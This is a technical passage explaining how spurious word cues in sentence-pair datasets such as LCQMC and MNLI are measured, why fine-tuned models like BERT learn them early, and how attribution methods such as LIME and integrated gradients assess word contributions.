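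For "handy", with the base rate as *p*₀, the numerator is 0.943 − 0.580 = 0.363 and the denominator is √(0.580 × 0.420 / 35) = 0.083, so *z* is about 4.3. That would be very strong evidence for a single word chosen in advance. But LCQMC has 58,230 different words, and testing each at the 1 per cent level would produce up to 582 false alarms even if no word were linked to the label. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so the probability of a false alarm for each word must be below 0.01/58,230, or about 0.00000017. This corresponds to a *z* of about 5.1, so "handy" is not significant after the correction.

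The word would pass the test if *p*₀ were 0.5, since *z* would then be 5.2. Gardner and colleagues' theory implies equal shares for the labels, because they hold that a single word should give no information about the label. In SNLI, which they tested, the three labels are equally common, so *p*₀ is one third whether it is set to equal shares or to the base rate. But with *p*₀ at 0.5 in LCQMC, a word whose share of label 1 exactly equals the base rate would exceed the threshold once it occurred about 1,000 times. The test would then flag common words merely because the dataset has more matching pairs than non-matching ones.

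The base rate, meaning each label's share of the dataset, is the better choice of *p*₀ for an unbalanced dataset. Fang, Do and colleagues (2023) used it in *CKBP v2* to examine a test set for judging whether statements of everyday knowledge are plausible. Only about 22 per cent of the statements are. They applied the Bonferroni correction and required each word to occur at least 20 times. The statistical test flagged 83 of 3,852 words.

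The skew of "handy" may be real even though the word fails the test against the base rate. The formula assumes that *n* is large, and 35 is not very large. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution gives a probability of about 1 in 550,000 that a word with no link to the label would have label 1 in at least 33 of 35 pairs. Even if all 58,230 words occurred 35 times each, the expected number this skewed towards label 1 by chance would be only 0.1. The Bonferroni threshold is stricter because it limits the probability of even one false alarm in the whole vocabulary.

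All these calculations treat the pairs as independent, but ten pairs that share one question containing "handy" provide less evidence than ten unrelated pairs.

### The same words under each measure

The table compares the two real words with the invented one. The scores for "float" are for label 0, which has a base rate of 42.0 per cent, and those for the other two words are for label 1.

| Measure | "Float" (5 of 5) | "Handy" (33 of 35) | Invented common word (12,400 of 20,000) |
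|---|---|---|---|
| Biased degree | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| PMI | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| PMI, add-100 smoothing | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| LMI, in millionths | 1.5 | 5.4 | 277 |
| *z* against the base rate | 2.6 | 4.3 | 11.4 |

The degree and plain PMI rank "float" first and the common word last. The other three measures reverse that order. (Smoothing raises the common word's PMI only because it lowers the base rate for label 1.) A cut-off of 0.8 on the degree would exclude the common word, although the evidence linking it to the label is by far the strongest of the three.

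"Handy" matters more to a classifier on a single pair, but the common word matters more over the whole training set. If a model always gives label 1 its base rate of 58 per cent, adding each word's counts reduces the loss by an average of 0.34 on pairs with "handy". On pairs with the common word, the average reduction is only 0.003, too little to change any prediction by itself. But there are 20,000 such pairs, so the total reduction is about 65, compared with 12 for "handy".

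Gardner and colleagues found many common biased words in SNLI that a ranking by PMI would miss. The words "for" and "to" have the two highest *z* values for neutral, and "there" has the highest for entailment.

### How many biased words are there?

Using their cut-offs of 3 occurrences and 0.8, Du and colleagues found that about 27 per cent of the words in LCQMC's training set are biased, and that 41.15 per cent of its pairs contain at least one. The same words occur in 25.97 per cent of the pairs in LCQMC's test set, and in 32.25 per cent and 24.98 per cent of those in two other question-matching datasets, DuQM and OPPO. The share is lower in LCQMC's test set than in its training set at least partly because many of the words are rare and don't reappear.

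The figures for NLI are much lower.

| Training set | Words | Biased words | Biased examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCQMC | 58,230 | 15,866 (27%) | 98,260 (41.15%) |
| SNLI | 42,567 | 1,261 (3%) | 26,590 (4.84%) |
| MNLI | 101,705 | 202 (0.2%) | 993 (0.25%) |

SNLI and MNLI contain many lexical cues. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, and it correctly labelled 67 per cent of SNLI's test set and about 53 per cent of MNLI's, compared with about 35 per cent for always guessing the most common label. The classifier must have relied largely on cues too weak or too scattered to reach a degree of 0.8.

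The design of the datasets also lowers the counts. Each premise comes with one hypothesis of each label, so a word in a premise occurs equally often with all three labels. Counting a word wherever it appears in the pair therefore dilutes any skew it has in the hypotheses. "Cat" could be a strong sign of contradiction in hypotheses and still have a low degree overall. Gururangan and colleagues avoided this by counting words only in the hypotheses.

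The cut-offs may also differ. Du and colleagues specify theirs for question matching, and 202 words is so few that they may have required more occurrences in MNLI. With three equally common labels, a word that occurs three times has the same label each time in 11 per cent of cases by chance, and a vocabulary of 100,000 words probably contains many words that rare.

### How much of this is chance?

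The same doubt applies to LCQMC, where the minimum is only three occurrences. If a word occurs three times and has no link with the label, the probability that all three of its pairs have label 1 is 0.580³, or 19.5 per cent, and the probability that all three have label 0 is 0.420³, or 7.4 per cent. Such a word therefore has a 27 per cent chance of counting as biased. The table gives this chance for other frequencies.

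| Occurrences | Needed for a degree of 0.8 | Biased towards 1 by chance | Biased towards 0 by chance | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 19.5% | 7.4% | 27% |
| 4 | 4 | 11.3% | 3.1% | 14% |
| 5 | 4 | 30.4% | 10.3% | 41% |
| 10 | 8 | 13.8% | 1.7% | 15% |
| 35 | 28 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | 0.5% |

The rate jumps at five occurrences because the rule then allows one exception. A list made with these cut-offs is bound to include many words by chance. "Float" may be one of them. A word with no link to the label would have label 0 in all five of its pairs 1.3 per cent of the time, so five matching labels are weak evidence in a vocabulary of 58,230 words.

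But chance can't account for the whole list. Because label 1 is more common, chance would produce at least 2.6 times as many words biased towards label 1 as towards label 0 in every row of the table. The actual list has 11,145 words biased towards label 0 and only 4,721 towards label 1. Even if all 4,721 were there by chance, chance would account for at most about 1,800 of the words biased towards label 0, leaving more than 9,000 unexplained.

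Recurring questions weaken this estimate but don't reverse it. Even if all of a rare word's occurrences came from one cluster of pairs with the same label, that label would still be more often 1 than 0.

A possible explanation is that a rare word tends to appear in only one question of a pair. Rare words are often specific, such as the name of a product or an illness, so if only one question contains such a word, the two questions probably differ in meaning. A matching pair is more likely to contain the word in both questions, and the two occurrences then count as only one pair with label 1. The random non-matching pairs added to LCQMC would strengthen the effect, since each combines two unrelated questions, each with its own rare words.

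An easy test of this hypothesis would be to divide each rare word's pairs into those where both questions contain the word and those where only one does, then compare the labels. If the hypothesis is right, label 0 should be concentrated in the pairs where only one question contains the word. Many of the 11,145 words would then be signs of low word overlap more than cues in their own right. The 41 per cent figure would also mean something different, because noticing that a word in one question has no counterpart in the other is part of comparing the questions.

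### Starting from a trained model

Counting can't distinguish words that properly bear on the label from words that don't. Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, tried to separate the two automatically, starting from the words that a trained model appears to use.

The method first runs a BERT classifier on a set of texts and records the last layer's attention from the opening marker to each word. A word's score is this attention, weighted by the predicted probability and averaged over all the texts. Some words that occur only a few times get very high scores by chance, so the method subtracts a penalty of λ / log(1 + count), where λ sets the penalty's strength.

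The next step is to compare two datasets for the same task. Wang and colleagues run the same model on both, rescale the importance scores to lie between 0 and 1, and look for words that are important in one dataset but not in the other. For example, "great" should matter in reviews of any kind, but "Spielberg" only in film reviews. The comparison also picks out words such as "delicious", which is a legitimate sign of a good restaurant review but rarely occurs elsewhere.

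The final step is to replace each remaining word with synonyms and measure the change in accuracy. If accuracy hardly changes, the method treats the word as legitimate and drops it from the list. In one kitchen-product review, changing "bread" to "loaf" turned the prediction from negative to positive, which suggests that the model had associated the word "bread" with negative sentiment.

Wang and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether each of the top 50 words determined the sentiment of the sentences containing it, and counted a word as a true shortcut if it did not. For film reviews, the share of true shortcuts was 2 per cent after the first step, 4 per cent after the second and 32 per cent after the third. For Yelp reviews it rose from 18 to 30 to 56 per cent. For Amazon kitchen reviews, where the list consists largely of brand names such as Pyrex and Cuisinart, it rose from 78 to 100 per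 cent after the second step and stayed there. The later steps therefore help, but about two thirds of the final list for film reviews were still words that people considered relevant.

These experiments used single texts, and comparing datasets would be harder with sentence pairs. The method depends on the shortcut being absent from one of the datasets. Crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses in both SNLI and MNLI following similar instructions. If they tended to use "no" in contradictions, for example, the word could be important in both datasets, and the method would then classify it as legitimate. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) raise the same objection in *UNMASK*.

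### Starting from patterns

Some cues involve more than one word, or both sentences. *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction* (2022) looks for these cues by learning a grammar from the dataset. For sentence pairs, the grammar describes both sentences with a single tree. This suits pairs of similar sentences, but is too slow to compute for long sentences.

Ravuru and Srivastava have a language model propose the patterns instead. They drew 5,000 MNLI pairs and gave them to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in batches of 40. They did not give it the labels, so it could not tailor its suggestions to them. For each batch, it suggested up to five patterns and wrote a line of code for each that returns true or false for any pair, for example by checking whether the hypothesis contains "never", "no" or "not". Running code is more reliable than asking a language model whether a pattern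 is present. When they tried asking models, the best one agreed with the code 93.9 per cent of the time.

This produced 625 candidates. Removing duplicates left 395, and 301 remained after a second language model checked the code and GPT-4o repaired it. Merging patterns that had similar descriptions and were true of mostly the same pairs reduced the total to 172.

Ravuru and Srivastava used the labels only after this step. They set aside 30 per cent of the pairs and tested each pattern against each label on the rest, using Fisher's exact test. This test gives the probability of a split at least that uneven if pattern and label were unrelated, and it remains valid for small counts. To correct for the number of tests, they used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged patterns. The Bonferroni correction instead limits the probability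 of any false alarm. A pattern also needed an odds ratio of at least 1.5, meaning that the odds of the label were at least 1.5 times as high with the pattern as without it. It then had to pass again on the pairs set aside. After further filtering and grouping, the ten highest-scoring patterns remained.

Three of the ten patterns are versions of word overlap, which predicts entailment. Negation in the hypothesis predicts contradiction (odds ratio 2.86), and a hypothesis more than 1.5 times as long as its premise predicts neutral (3.26). The pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.01, is a word like "always" or "every" in the premise paired with one like "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. Counting single words could not reveal this pattern. Whether it is spurious is also debatable, since "always" and "never" often do contradict each other.

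UNMASK's advantage over single-word counts was clearer on a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, in which mentions of certain groups of people correlate with toxicity. The ten words with the highest PMI were all insults, while the patterns from UNMASK included terms for six of the eight groups that the dataset's makers had marked. But on film reviews, the statistical stage selected words such as "excellent" and "terrible", which are directly relevant to the task. A significant correlation that replicates may still be legitimate, and Ravuru and Srivastava leave the question of which patterns the model uses to later experiments on it.

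UNMASK would be a poor way to find words like "handy". The odds ratio for "handy" in LCQMC is about 12, higher than for any of the ten MNLI patterns, but a random sample of 5,000 pairs would contain the word only 0.7 times on average. A sample that size can reveal only fairly common patterns. UNMASK would also miss cues that no simple code can detect, such as topic or style.

### Choosing a measure

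The biased degree is the accuracy of the rule "predict this label whenever the word appears", so it is the right measure for finding individual examples whose label is nearly determined by one word, for instance to reduce their weight in training. Smoothed PMI works well for a readable account of annotators' habits if the smoothing constant suits the size of the dataset. LMI is better for finding cues that affect many examples, and for comparing datasets if one counts the same kind of phrase in each.

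None of these indicates whether a skew is more than chance, so a list of biased words should also pass a significance test. The test should use the base rate if the dataset is unbalanced, and it should be exact for rare words. The Bonferroni correction is appropriate when a single false positive would matter, as in a claim that a particular word is biased. Benjamini–Hochberg misses fewer real cues, so it is better for a list that will be checked further. For LCQMC, keeping the 0.8 cut-off and adding an exact test with Benjamini–Hochberg at the 1 per cent level would remove "float". "Handy" would stay as long as at least ten other words had evidence as strong.

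## Why does fine-tuning pick these words up early?

A word such as "handy" is in the input from the first training step, but the network has to build a comparison of two questions out of several parts. Fine-tuning uses gradient descent, which lowers the loss by adjusting the weights in small steps, and the network tends to learn to use the word before it learns to make the comparison. Two teams, each with a first author named Du, looked for this effect by changing the order of the training examples.

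### Two experiments on the order of training

Yanrui Du and colleagues divided the LCQMC training set into 98,260 biased examples and 140,506 unbiased ones. They fine-tuned BERT, ERNIE and RoBERTa with the biased examples first, with the biased examples last, and in random order, for two or three epochs (passes through the data). With the biased examples first, the training loss fell faster than in random order, rose slightly when the unbiased examples began, and then fell again. With the biased examples last, the loss fell more slowly at first, then faster once the biased examples began. All three models showed this pattern in every epoch.

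The curves show that biased examples are easier as a group, but the biased words may not be the reason. Many biased examples with label 0 may also have low word overlap, which would indicate the label too. A model can hardly learn the rarest words in one epoch. "Float", for example, occurs in five pairs, so the model has trained on no examples of it before the first pair and only one before the second. Yet the loss on biased examples fell faster even in the first epoch, so more frequent words or some other property must account for part of the difference.

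A model that had learned only the biased words would be guessing on the unbiased examples, with a loss of about 0.69 or higher. If the loss rose only slightly, the model had also learned something that works on both groups, such as word overlap, weaker word cues or some real comparison. The experiment tracked only the training loss, which came from different examples in each phase, so it can't show which of these the model learned.

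Mengnan Du and colleagues gave each MNLI training pair a shortcut score with two parts. The first is whether either of the two words that contributed most to the prediction is in the top 5 per cent by local mutual information. The second is how similar the words' contributions were after the first epoch and at the end of training, and it is zero if the predicted label changed in between. They split the pairs into a high-scoring "shortcut" half and a low-scoring "hard" half, trained BERT on one half and then the other, and checked accuracy on separate validation data ten times during the first epoch. When the shortcut half came first, accuracy rose over the first five checks, then fell during the hard half while validation loss rose.

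Part of this result is guaranteed by how they split the data. A pair scores high if the model's treatment of it had settled after one epoch, so the shortcut half is bound to contain pairs that the model learns early. The hard half may also contain more mislabelled pairs, which would lower accuracy with or without shortcuts. The team also kept BERT's weights fixed during the first epoch and trained only a classifier on top of them. The result therefore concerns what is easy to read from BERT's existing features, and full fine-tuning could behave differently.

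### The same sentences with a planted cue

A cleaner test is to keep the sentences the same and change only the cue. In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) added a number to the hypothesis in 30 per cent of MNLI's training pairs. Each number stood for one of the three labels, and it matched the correct label in 90, 80, 70 or 60 per cent of those pairs, depending on the version of the data. During training, they tested BERT on pairs where the number was always right and on pairs where it was always wrong.

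Early in training, accuracy reached 100 per cent on the first test and dropped to almost 0 on the second, so BERT was predicting from the number alone. The effect was clearest at 90 per cent but appeared in all four versions. The difficulty of the sentences can't explain the gap, since the two tests differed only in the number. However, a code number is more conspicuous than an ordinary word, so BERT may take longer to pick up words like "handy".

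These early predictions were not confident. After one pass through 5,000 examples, most had a probability of about 0.4, compared with 0.33 for blind guessing among three labels. If the model gives no weight to anything else, even a small weight on one cue is enough to decide the answer.

### An illustration with one word and one comparison

An invented example shows where the word's head start comes from. Each pair of questions has three features, coded as +1 or −1:

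- *a* is +1 if the first question is about garlic and −1 if it is about ginger.
- *b* is the same for the second question.
- *s* is +1 if the pair contains "handy" and −1 if it doesn't.

The questions match if they are about the same thing, so the label *y* (+1 for a match, −1 otherwise) is the product *ab*. All four combinations of *a* and *b* are equally common. The word agrees with the label 90 per cent of the time, whatever the topics are. The model computes

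score = *ws* + *pa* + *qb* + *uvab*

and gives a match the probability 1/(1 + e^(−score)). The last term is the comparison. It has two weights, *u* and *v*, because a network has to bring both features together before their product can affect the score. Let *w*, *p* and *q* start at 0, and *u* and *v* at 0.01.

Gradient descent changes each weight at a rate equal to the average of error × *y* × (whatever multiplies that weight in the score). The error is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the correct label, so at the start it is 0.5 for every pair. The rates are

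- for *w*: 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.4
- for *p* and *q*: 0, because the topic of one question alone gives no information about whether the pair matches
- for *u* and *v*: 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005.

The word's weight grows 80 times as fast as the weights for the comparison, even though the comparison is always right and the word is wrong in one pair out of ten. The word's weight keeps growing until the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the label the word indicates. The error is then 0.1 on nine pairs in ten and 0.9 on the tenth, an average of 0.18.

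| Stage | Average error | Rate for the word | Rate for either topic alone | Rate for the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Model uses the word | 0.18 | 0 | 0 | 0.0018 |

The gradient for learning to compare meaning is now only 36 per cent of its original size, so the model learns the comparison about 2.8 times more slowly. Half of the remaining gradient comes from the one pair in ten where the word predicts the wrong label. If the word predicted the right label 99 per cent of the time, only 4 per cent of the original gradient would remain.

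This example exaggerates the problem because its word is informative about every pair. In LCQMC, 41 per cent of the training pairs contain a biased word. If each of those pairs had a 90 per cent reliable cue and the others had none, the gradient for learning the comparison would keep 0.41 × 0.36 + 0.59, or 74 per cent, of its size. By this rough estimate, biased words alone would delay that learning only mildly, although word overlap would add to the delay.

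### What happens in small networks

The 36 per cent is one case of a general formula. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) consider a network in which one part already makes the best possible use of a cue that matches the label a fraction λ of the time. They show that the gradient for the true feature is then 4λ(1 − λ) times what it would be without the cue.

They also trained small networks on labels that depended on the product of several inputs. With unlimited fresh data, the networks eventually learned the true rule even when the cue was right 99 per cent of the time, but when data was limited, the delay in learning the rule led to worse performance. Networks that had learned the rule still kept a strong cue in a largely separate group of neurons. When the true rule had simpler parts that a network could learn one at a time, the network learned the rule and the cue together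 instead of learning the cue first.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study almost the same situation as the garlic example. The product of two inputs gives the label, a third input (the cue) usually agrees with the label, and the rest are noise. They prove that a two-layer network learns the cue first, at an exponential rate. If the share of exceptions shrinks faster than 1/log *d* as the number of inputs *d* grows, the network ends up wrong on nearly all of them, even with about as much data as it would need to learn the product without the cue.

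If the share of exceptions stays fixed, the product can overtake the cue. LaBonte and Muthukumar have simulations of this and a simplified calculation, but no full proof. In the calculation, the time until the product catches up is

log(√γ / *c*) / (2ε(1 − ε)γ), with γ = log((1 − ε)/ε),

where ε is the share of exceptions and *c* is the product's initial strength. With *c* at 0.01, reducing the exceptions from 10 to 1 per cent makes the wait 4.7 times as long. The garlic example would suggest about nine times, but in a network the output weights that grow with the cue also speed up the product.

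Another theoretical paper, *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It finds that gradient descent favours shortcuts when each step uses the whole dataset, but favours the true features when each step uses a small random batch. This result and LaBonte and Muthukumar's could both be right, because they apply to different conditions. LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof assumes very large batches, which leave little randomness, and covers a limited training time, while the game-theoretic result concerns which outcome is stable in the long run. Neither theory fits the experiments of Yanrui Du and colleagues well, since they used batches of 64 for two or three epochs.

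How quickly a network learns a cue depends on the cue's strength as well as how often it is right. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a condition under which a simplified network learns the cue faster than the true feature: the cue's strength times (2α − 1) must exceed the true feature's strength, where α is how often the cue agrees with the label. For a cue that is right 90 per cent of the time, 2α − 1 is 0.8, so the true feature can keep up if it is at least 80 per cent as strong as the cue.

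### What pretraining changes

A pretrained model already has features that encode grammar and meaning, rather than starting with the comparison at 0.01, and some of these features may make comparing two sentences easy. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) tested whether a model's use of a shortcut depends on how easy the true feature is to extract compared with the cue, and on how often the training data contradict the cue.

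They measured extractability with minimum description length. This is the number of bits needed to send a feature's value for every example, using a classifier that trains on the values already sent to predict the next ones. Good predictions save bits, so a feature that the classifier learns quickly has a short description.

In their first experiments, they trained a small network from scratch on sequences of ten numbers, with the presence of a 2 as the cue. The cue took about 400 bits to describe. When the true feature was the presence of a 1, which took 290 bits, the network made no errors once 0.1 per cent of the training examples contradicted the cue. When the true feature was whether the first and last numbers were equal, which took almost 400,000 bits, the network kept relying on the cue even when a large share of the examples contradicted it. Of the features they tried, this one is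 most like sentence-pair classification, because it requires comparing two separate parts of the input.

They then fine-tuned pretrained models to judge whether sentences were grammatical, using 20 combinations of a cue and a grammatical feature. For each combination, they found the smallest share of counterexamples in the training data that made the model almost perfect. The easier the true feature was to extract relative to the cue, the fewer counterexamples the model needed. The rank correlation between relative ease and the share needed was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the true feature was easier to extract than the cue, models could learn it with no counterexamples.

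Lovering and colleagues warn that they have not shown that extractability is the cause. They also used single sentences generated from templates, so their results may not apply to question matching. But the finding helps explain the garlic example. If BERT already encodes whether two questions name the same food, fine-tuning only has to learn to use that feature, and it learns "handy" only a little sooner. If BERT encodes a difference poorly, fine-tuning would still learn the word first.

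*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) found a similar preference when models learned from rewards instead of labelled examples. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) trained language-model agents that could call a search engine or run Python code. A search-related cue planted in factual training questions later triggered needless searches on maths problems, raising the paper's measure of them by 9.5 to 39.2. A code-related cue planted equally often in maths training problems had almost no such effect on factual questions (changes of −0.3 to 3.8). A cue's frequency was therefore not enough to predict whether the agents would learn it.

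In image experiments, *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) found that models relied less on texture if texture had been a poor guide to the label early in training. Later fine-tuning on data where texture did predict the label could quickly undo this benefit.

### A few hundred counterexamples

Pretrained models do better than models trained from scratch on some tests designed so that shortcuts fail. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues traced this to a small number of training examples that contradict the shortcut (*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, 2020). They studied word overlap rather than single words, but the gradient argument applies to both.

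In 727 MNLI training pairs, under 0.2 per cent of the data, every hypothesis word also occurs in the premise but the premise does not entail the hypothesis. On HANS, where word overlap is misleading, BERT scored 62.5 per cent and the larger RoBERTa 77.1, while a BERT without pretraining scored 49.9, no better than guessing. Tu and colleagues then removed non-entailment pairs from the training set, starting with those that had the highest overlap. Once they had removed 6.4 per cent, most of the pretrained models also scored close to chance. Removing the same number of random examples did not have this effect. Pretraining had therefore helped the models generalize from the few exceptions in the training data, but had not made those exceptions unnecessary.

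The number of counterexamples models need depends on the pattern. The question-matching set from Quora has 247 non-matching pairs in which both questions use exactly the same words. Pretraining did not help on PAWS, a test of such pairs. BERT scored 36.1 per cent, and a copy of the same network fine-tuned in the same way without pretraining scored 40.6. PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 in HANS, and often differ only in the order of two words. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on examples from each test, the models quickly reached 100 per cent on HANS but struggled to reach 90 on PAWS with almost 12,000 examples. This fits Lovering and colleagues' result that models need more counterexamples when a feature is harder to extract.

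Exceptions also take longer to learn. BERT's accuracy on ordinary MNLI data levelled off after about three epochs, while its HANS accuracy kept rising until about the tenth. The training loss on high-overlap exceptions took more than 15 epochs to approach zero. Stopping when ordinary validation accuracy levels off, as is common, therefore ends training while the model is still learning from examples that contradict the shortcut. Several training methods use this gap by giving more weight to examples that a model learns late or forgets.

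### Fine-tuning on very few examples

This problem is worse with a small training set. A random 0.1 per cent of MNLI would contain, on average, fewer than one of the 727 exceptions.

In *Pathologies of Pre-trained Language Models in Few-shot Fine-tuning*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on up to 1 per cent of SNLI and tested them on SNLI and the more varied MNLI.

| SNLI training pairs (approximate) | BERT on SNLI | BERT on MNLI | RoBERTa on SNLI | RoBERTa on MNLI |
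|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.3% | 33.0% | 33.6% | 33.2% |
| 55 | 48.5% | 34.8% | 36.3% | 32.5% |
| 550 | 69.1% | 38.3% | 77.0% | 54.7% |
| 5,500 | 80.3% | 58.8% | 85.4% | 70.5% |

After fine-tuning on 550 SNLI pairs, BERT classified more than two thirds of SNLI pairs correctly but little more than a third of MNLI pairs, where guessing would give about a third. Most of what it had learned worked only on sentences like those in its training set. The table alone doesn't show that BERT had learned a shortcut, since MNLI is also harder. Chen and colleagues therefore looked at which words contributed most to the predictions, and concluded that the early gains came largely from stop words (common words such as "the") and word overlap.

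In the question-matching experiments, BERT trained on 0.1 per cent of the Quora pairs scored 73.7 per cent on Quora and 86.7 per cent on pairs of Twitter sentences. A program that always answered "no match" would score almost as well on the Twitter pairs, because about 81 per cent of them do not match.

With so few examples, a model has little chance to learn rare words with a high biased degree, such as "handy". Fine-tuning should instead favour the common words that rank highest by local mutual information.

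## How is a word's contribution to a prediction measured?

A word can be a strong cue in the training data and still have little effect on a trained model's predictions. Researchers measure this effect by scoring each word with an attribution method, or by editing the input and recording how the prediction changes. The two approaches can disagree, and both are harder to interpret for sentence pairs than for single texts.

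### LIME on one question pair

LIME is an attribution method that needs only a classifier's outputs. It hides different sets of words, records the predictions and fits a simple formula to them.

Suppose a classifier labels a pair of very short questions, "handy torch" and "handy peeler", whose correct label is 0. It gives label 1 a probability of 0.9 if "handy" appears anywhere in the pair and 0.3 if it does not, and it ignores the other words. LIME then works as follows.

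1. It makes altered copies of the pair by masking random subsets of the words. Only 15 subsets of these four words leave at least one word visible, so the example can use them all. For longer inputs, LIME takes a sample.
2. It runs the classifier on each copy and records the probability of label 1.
3. It gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original. A common weight is exp(−*d*²/σ²), where *d* is the cosine distance, equal to 1 − √(*k*/*n*) if *k* of *n* words remain. The example uses σ = 0.25.
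4. It fits the formula *b*₀ + *b*₁*z*₁ + … + *b*ₙ*z*ₙ to the recorded probabilities by weighted least squares. Each *z* is 1 if that word is visible and 0 if not, and each *b* is that word's score.

| Visible words | Example | Number of copies | Probability of label 1 | Weight of each copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | handy torch / handy peeler | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Three | handy torch / – peeler | 4 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
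| Two, at least one "handy" | handy – / – peeler | 5 | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| Two, no "handy" | – torch / – peeler | 1 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| One, "handy" | handy – / – – | 2 | 0.9 | 0.02 |
| One, another word | – torch / – – | 2 | 0.3 | 0.02 |

The fit gives each "handy" a score of 0.13 and the other two words scores of about 0. This ranking is right, but 0.13 seems low for a word that raises the probability by 0.6. The score is low because "handy" occurs twice, so masking one copy changes nothing, and only three of the 15 altered pairs lack both copies. If the program masks both copies together, "handy" scores 0.6. Whether copies are masked together matters a great deal in question matching, since two questions that ask the same thing tend to share words.

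### Gradients and integrated gradients

Other methods look inside the network. A model represents each input word *i* as a vector *x*ᵢ and computes a score *f* for a label. The gradient of *f* with respect to *x*ᵢ measures how fast the score changes when each number in that vector changes slightly. To get one score per word, researchers often take the L2 norm, the length of the gradient vector:

*s*ᵢ = ‖∇*f*(*x*ᵢ)‖₂ = √( Σⱼ (∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢⱼ)² ).

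This score is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a word supports the label or counts against it. Another option, gradient times input, takes the dot product of the gradient and *x*ᵢ, which keeps the sign.

A word that strongly affects the prediction can also have a small gradient. Suppose a cue has strength *t* and the probability of the label is 1/(1 + e^(−6*t*)). At *t* = 1 the probability is 0.998, but the gradient is only 0.015 because the curve is nearly flat there. Removing the cue (*t* = 0) would lower the probability to 0.5.

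Integrated gradients deal with this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline *b*, which stands for missing information, to the actual input *x*:

IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) · (1/*m*) Σₖ ∇*f*(*b* + (*k*/*m*)(*x* − *b*)), for *k* = 1 to *m*,

with each gradient taken with respect to word *i*. In the example, the average gradient between *t* = 0 and *t* = 1 is about 0.498, which equals the rise in probability. The result depends on the baseline. Researchers have used vectors of zeros, the vector of the model's mask token and several others, and there is no obviously correct vector for "no word".

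### How biased words rank in question matching

Yanrui Du and colleagues applied LIME to BERT, ERNIE and RoBERTa after fine-tuning them on LCQMC. They ranked the words in each biased example by their contribution to the prediction and recorded where the biased words ranked. Biased words were among the top four about 80 per cent of the time on LCQMC's test set and on DuQM, and 68 per cent of the time on OPPO. Randomly chosen words, excluding stop words, were in the top four much less often.

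Ranking in the top four of about ten places is easy, so the counts for first place are more informative. The table gives these counts for BERT, and the shares for ERNIE and RoBERTa are all within 2.5 percentage points of BERT's.

| Test set | Words per pair | First place by chance | Word biased towards 0 ranks first | Word biased towards 1 ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCQMC | 11.1 | 9% | 551 of 1,777 (31%) | 753 of 1,543 (49%) |
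| DuQM | 9.5 | 11% | 824 of 2,375 (35%) | 336 of 1,095 (31%) |
| OPPO | 9.5 | 10% | 474 of 1,991 (24%) | 159 of 602 (26%) |

The chance column assumes that each pair contains one biased word, which occurs once. But a pair can contain several, or the same one in both questions, and Du and colleagues do not report the average number per pair. With two per pair, chance would be 18 per cent for LCQMC and 21 per cent for the other sets. The LCQMC results would still be well above chance, but OPPO's 24 per cent would hardly differ from it.

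The figure for the top four depends even more on how many biased words a pair contains. In an 11-word pair, at least one biased word would rank in the top four by chance 36 per cent of the time if the pair contains one, 62 per cent if it contains two and 79 per cent if it contains three. So the 80 per cent is well above chance only if most pairs contain one or two.

A high rank also doesn't show that the model used the word as a shortcut. In "how to fry eggs" and "how to fry egg noodles", the word "noodles" decides the label, so even a model that compared the questions perfectly should give it a large contribution. Many words biased towards label 0 may likewise be rare nouns that occur in only one of the two questions. Random words are a weak control for this, even with stop words excluded, because most are more common and less specific. A better control would be words of the same frequency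 that also occur in only one question but aren't skewed towards either label. If biased words outranked those, the skew would be the likely reason.

### Which words rank highest in NLI and fact verification

Mengnan Du and colleagues applied integrated gradients to BERT classifiers for MNLI and FEVER. They checked how often the highest-scoring words in a training pair were among the top 5 per cent of words ranked by local mutual information.

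| Dataset | Highest-scoring word is in the top 5% | At least one of the two highest | At least one of the three highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 25.3% | 51.3% | 66.0% |
| FEVER | 10.8% | 26.9% | 31.4% |

They conclude that the models rely heavily on these words, but they report no chance level, so the figures do not establish this. The top 5 per cent is mostly words like "the" and "not", punctuation and numbers, which make up far more than 5 per cent of running text. If a quarter of the words in an average MNLI pair were on the list, a method that picked words at random would also score 25 per cent.

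Their other result is harder to attribute to chance. The highest-scoring word was in the hypothesis in 75.8 per cent of entailment pairs, 94.6 per cent of contradictions and 96.3 per cent of neutral pairs, although the premise is usually the longer sentence. In FEVER it was in the claim in 83.8 to 99.9 per cent of examples, depending on the label. Annotators wrote the hypotheses and claims, so a model that relied on annotators' habits would produce this pattern.

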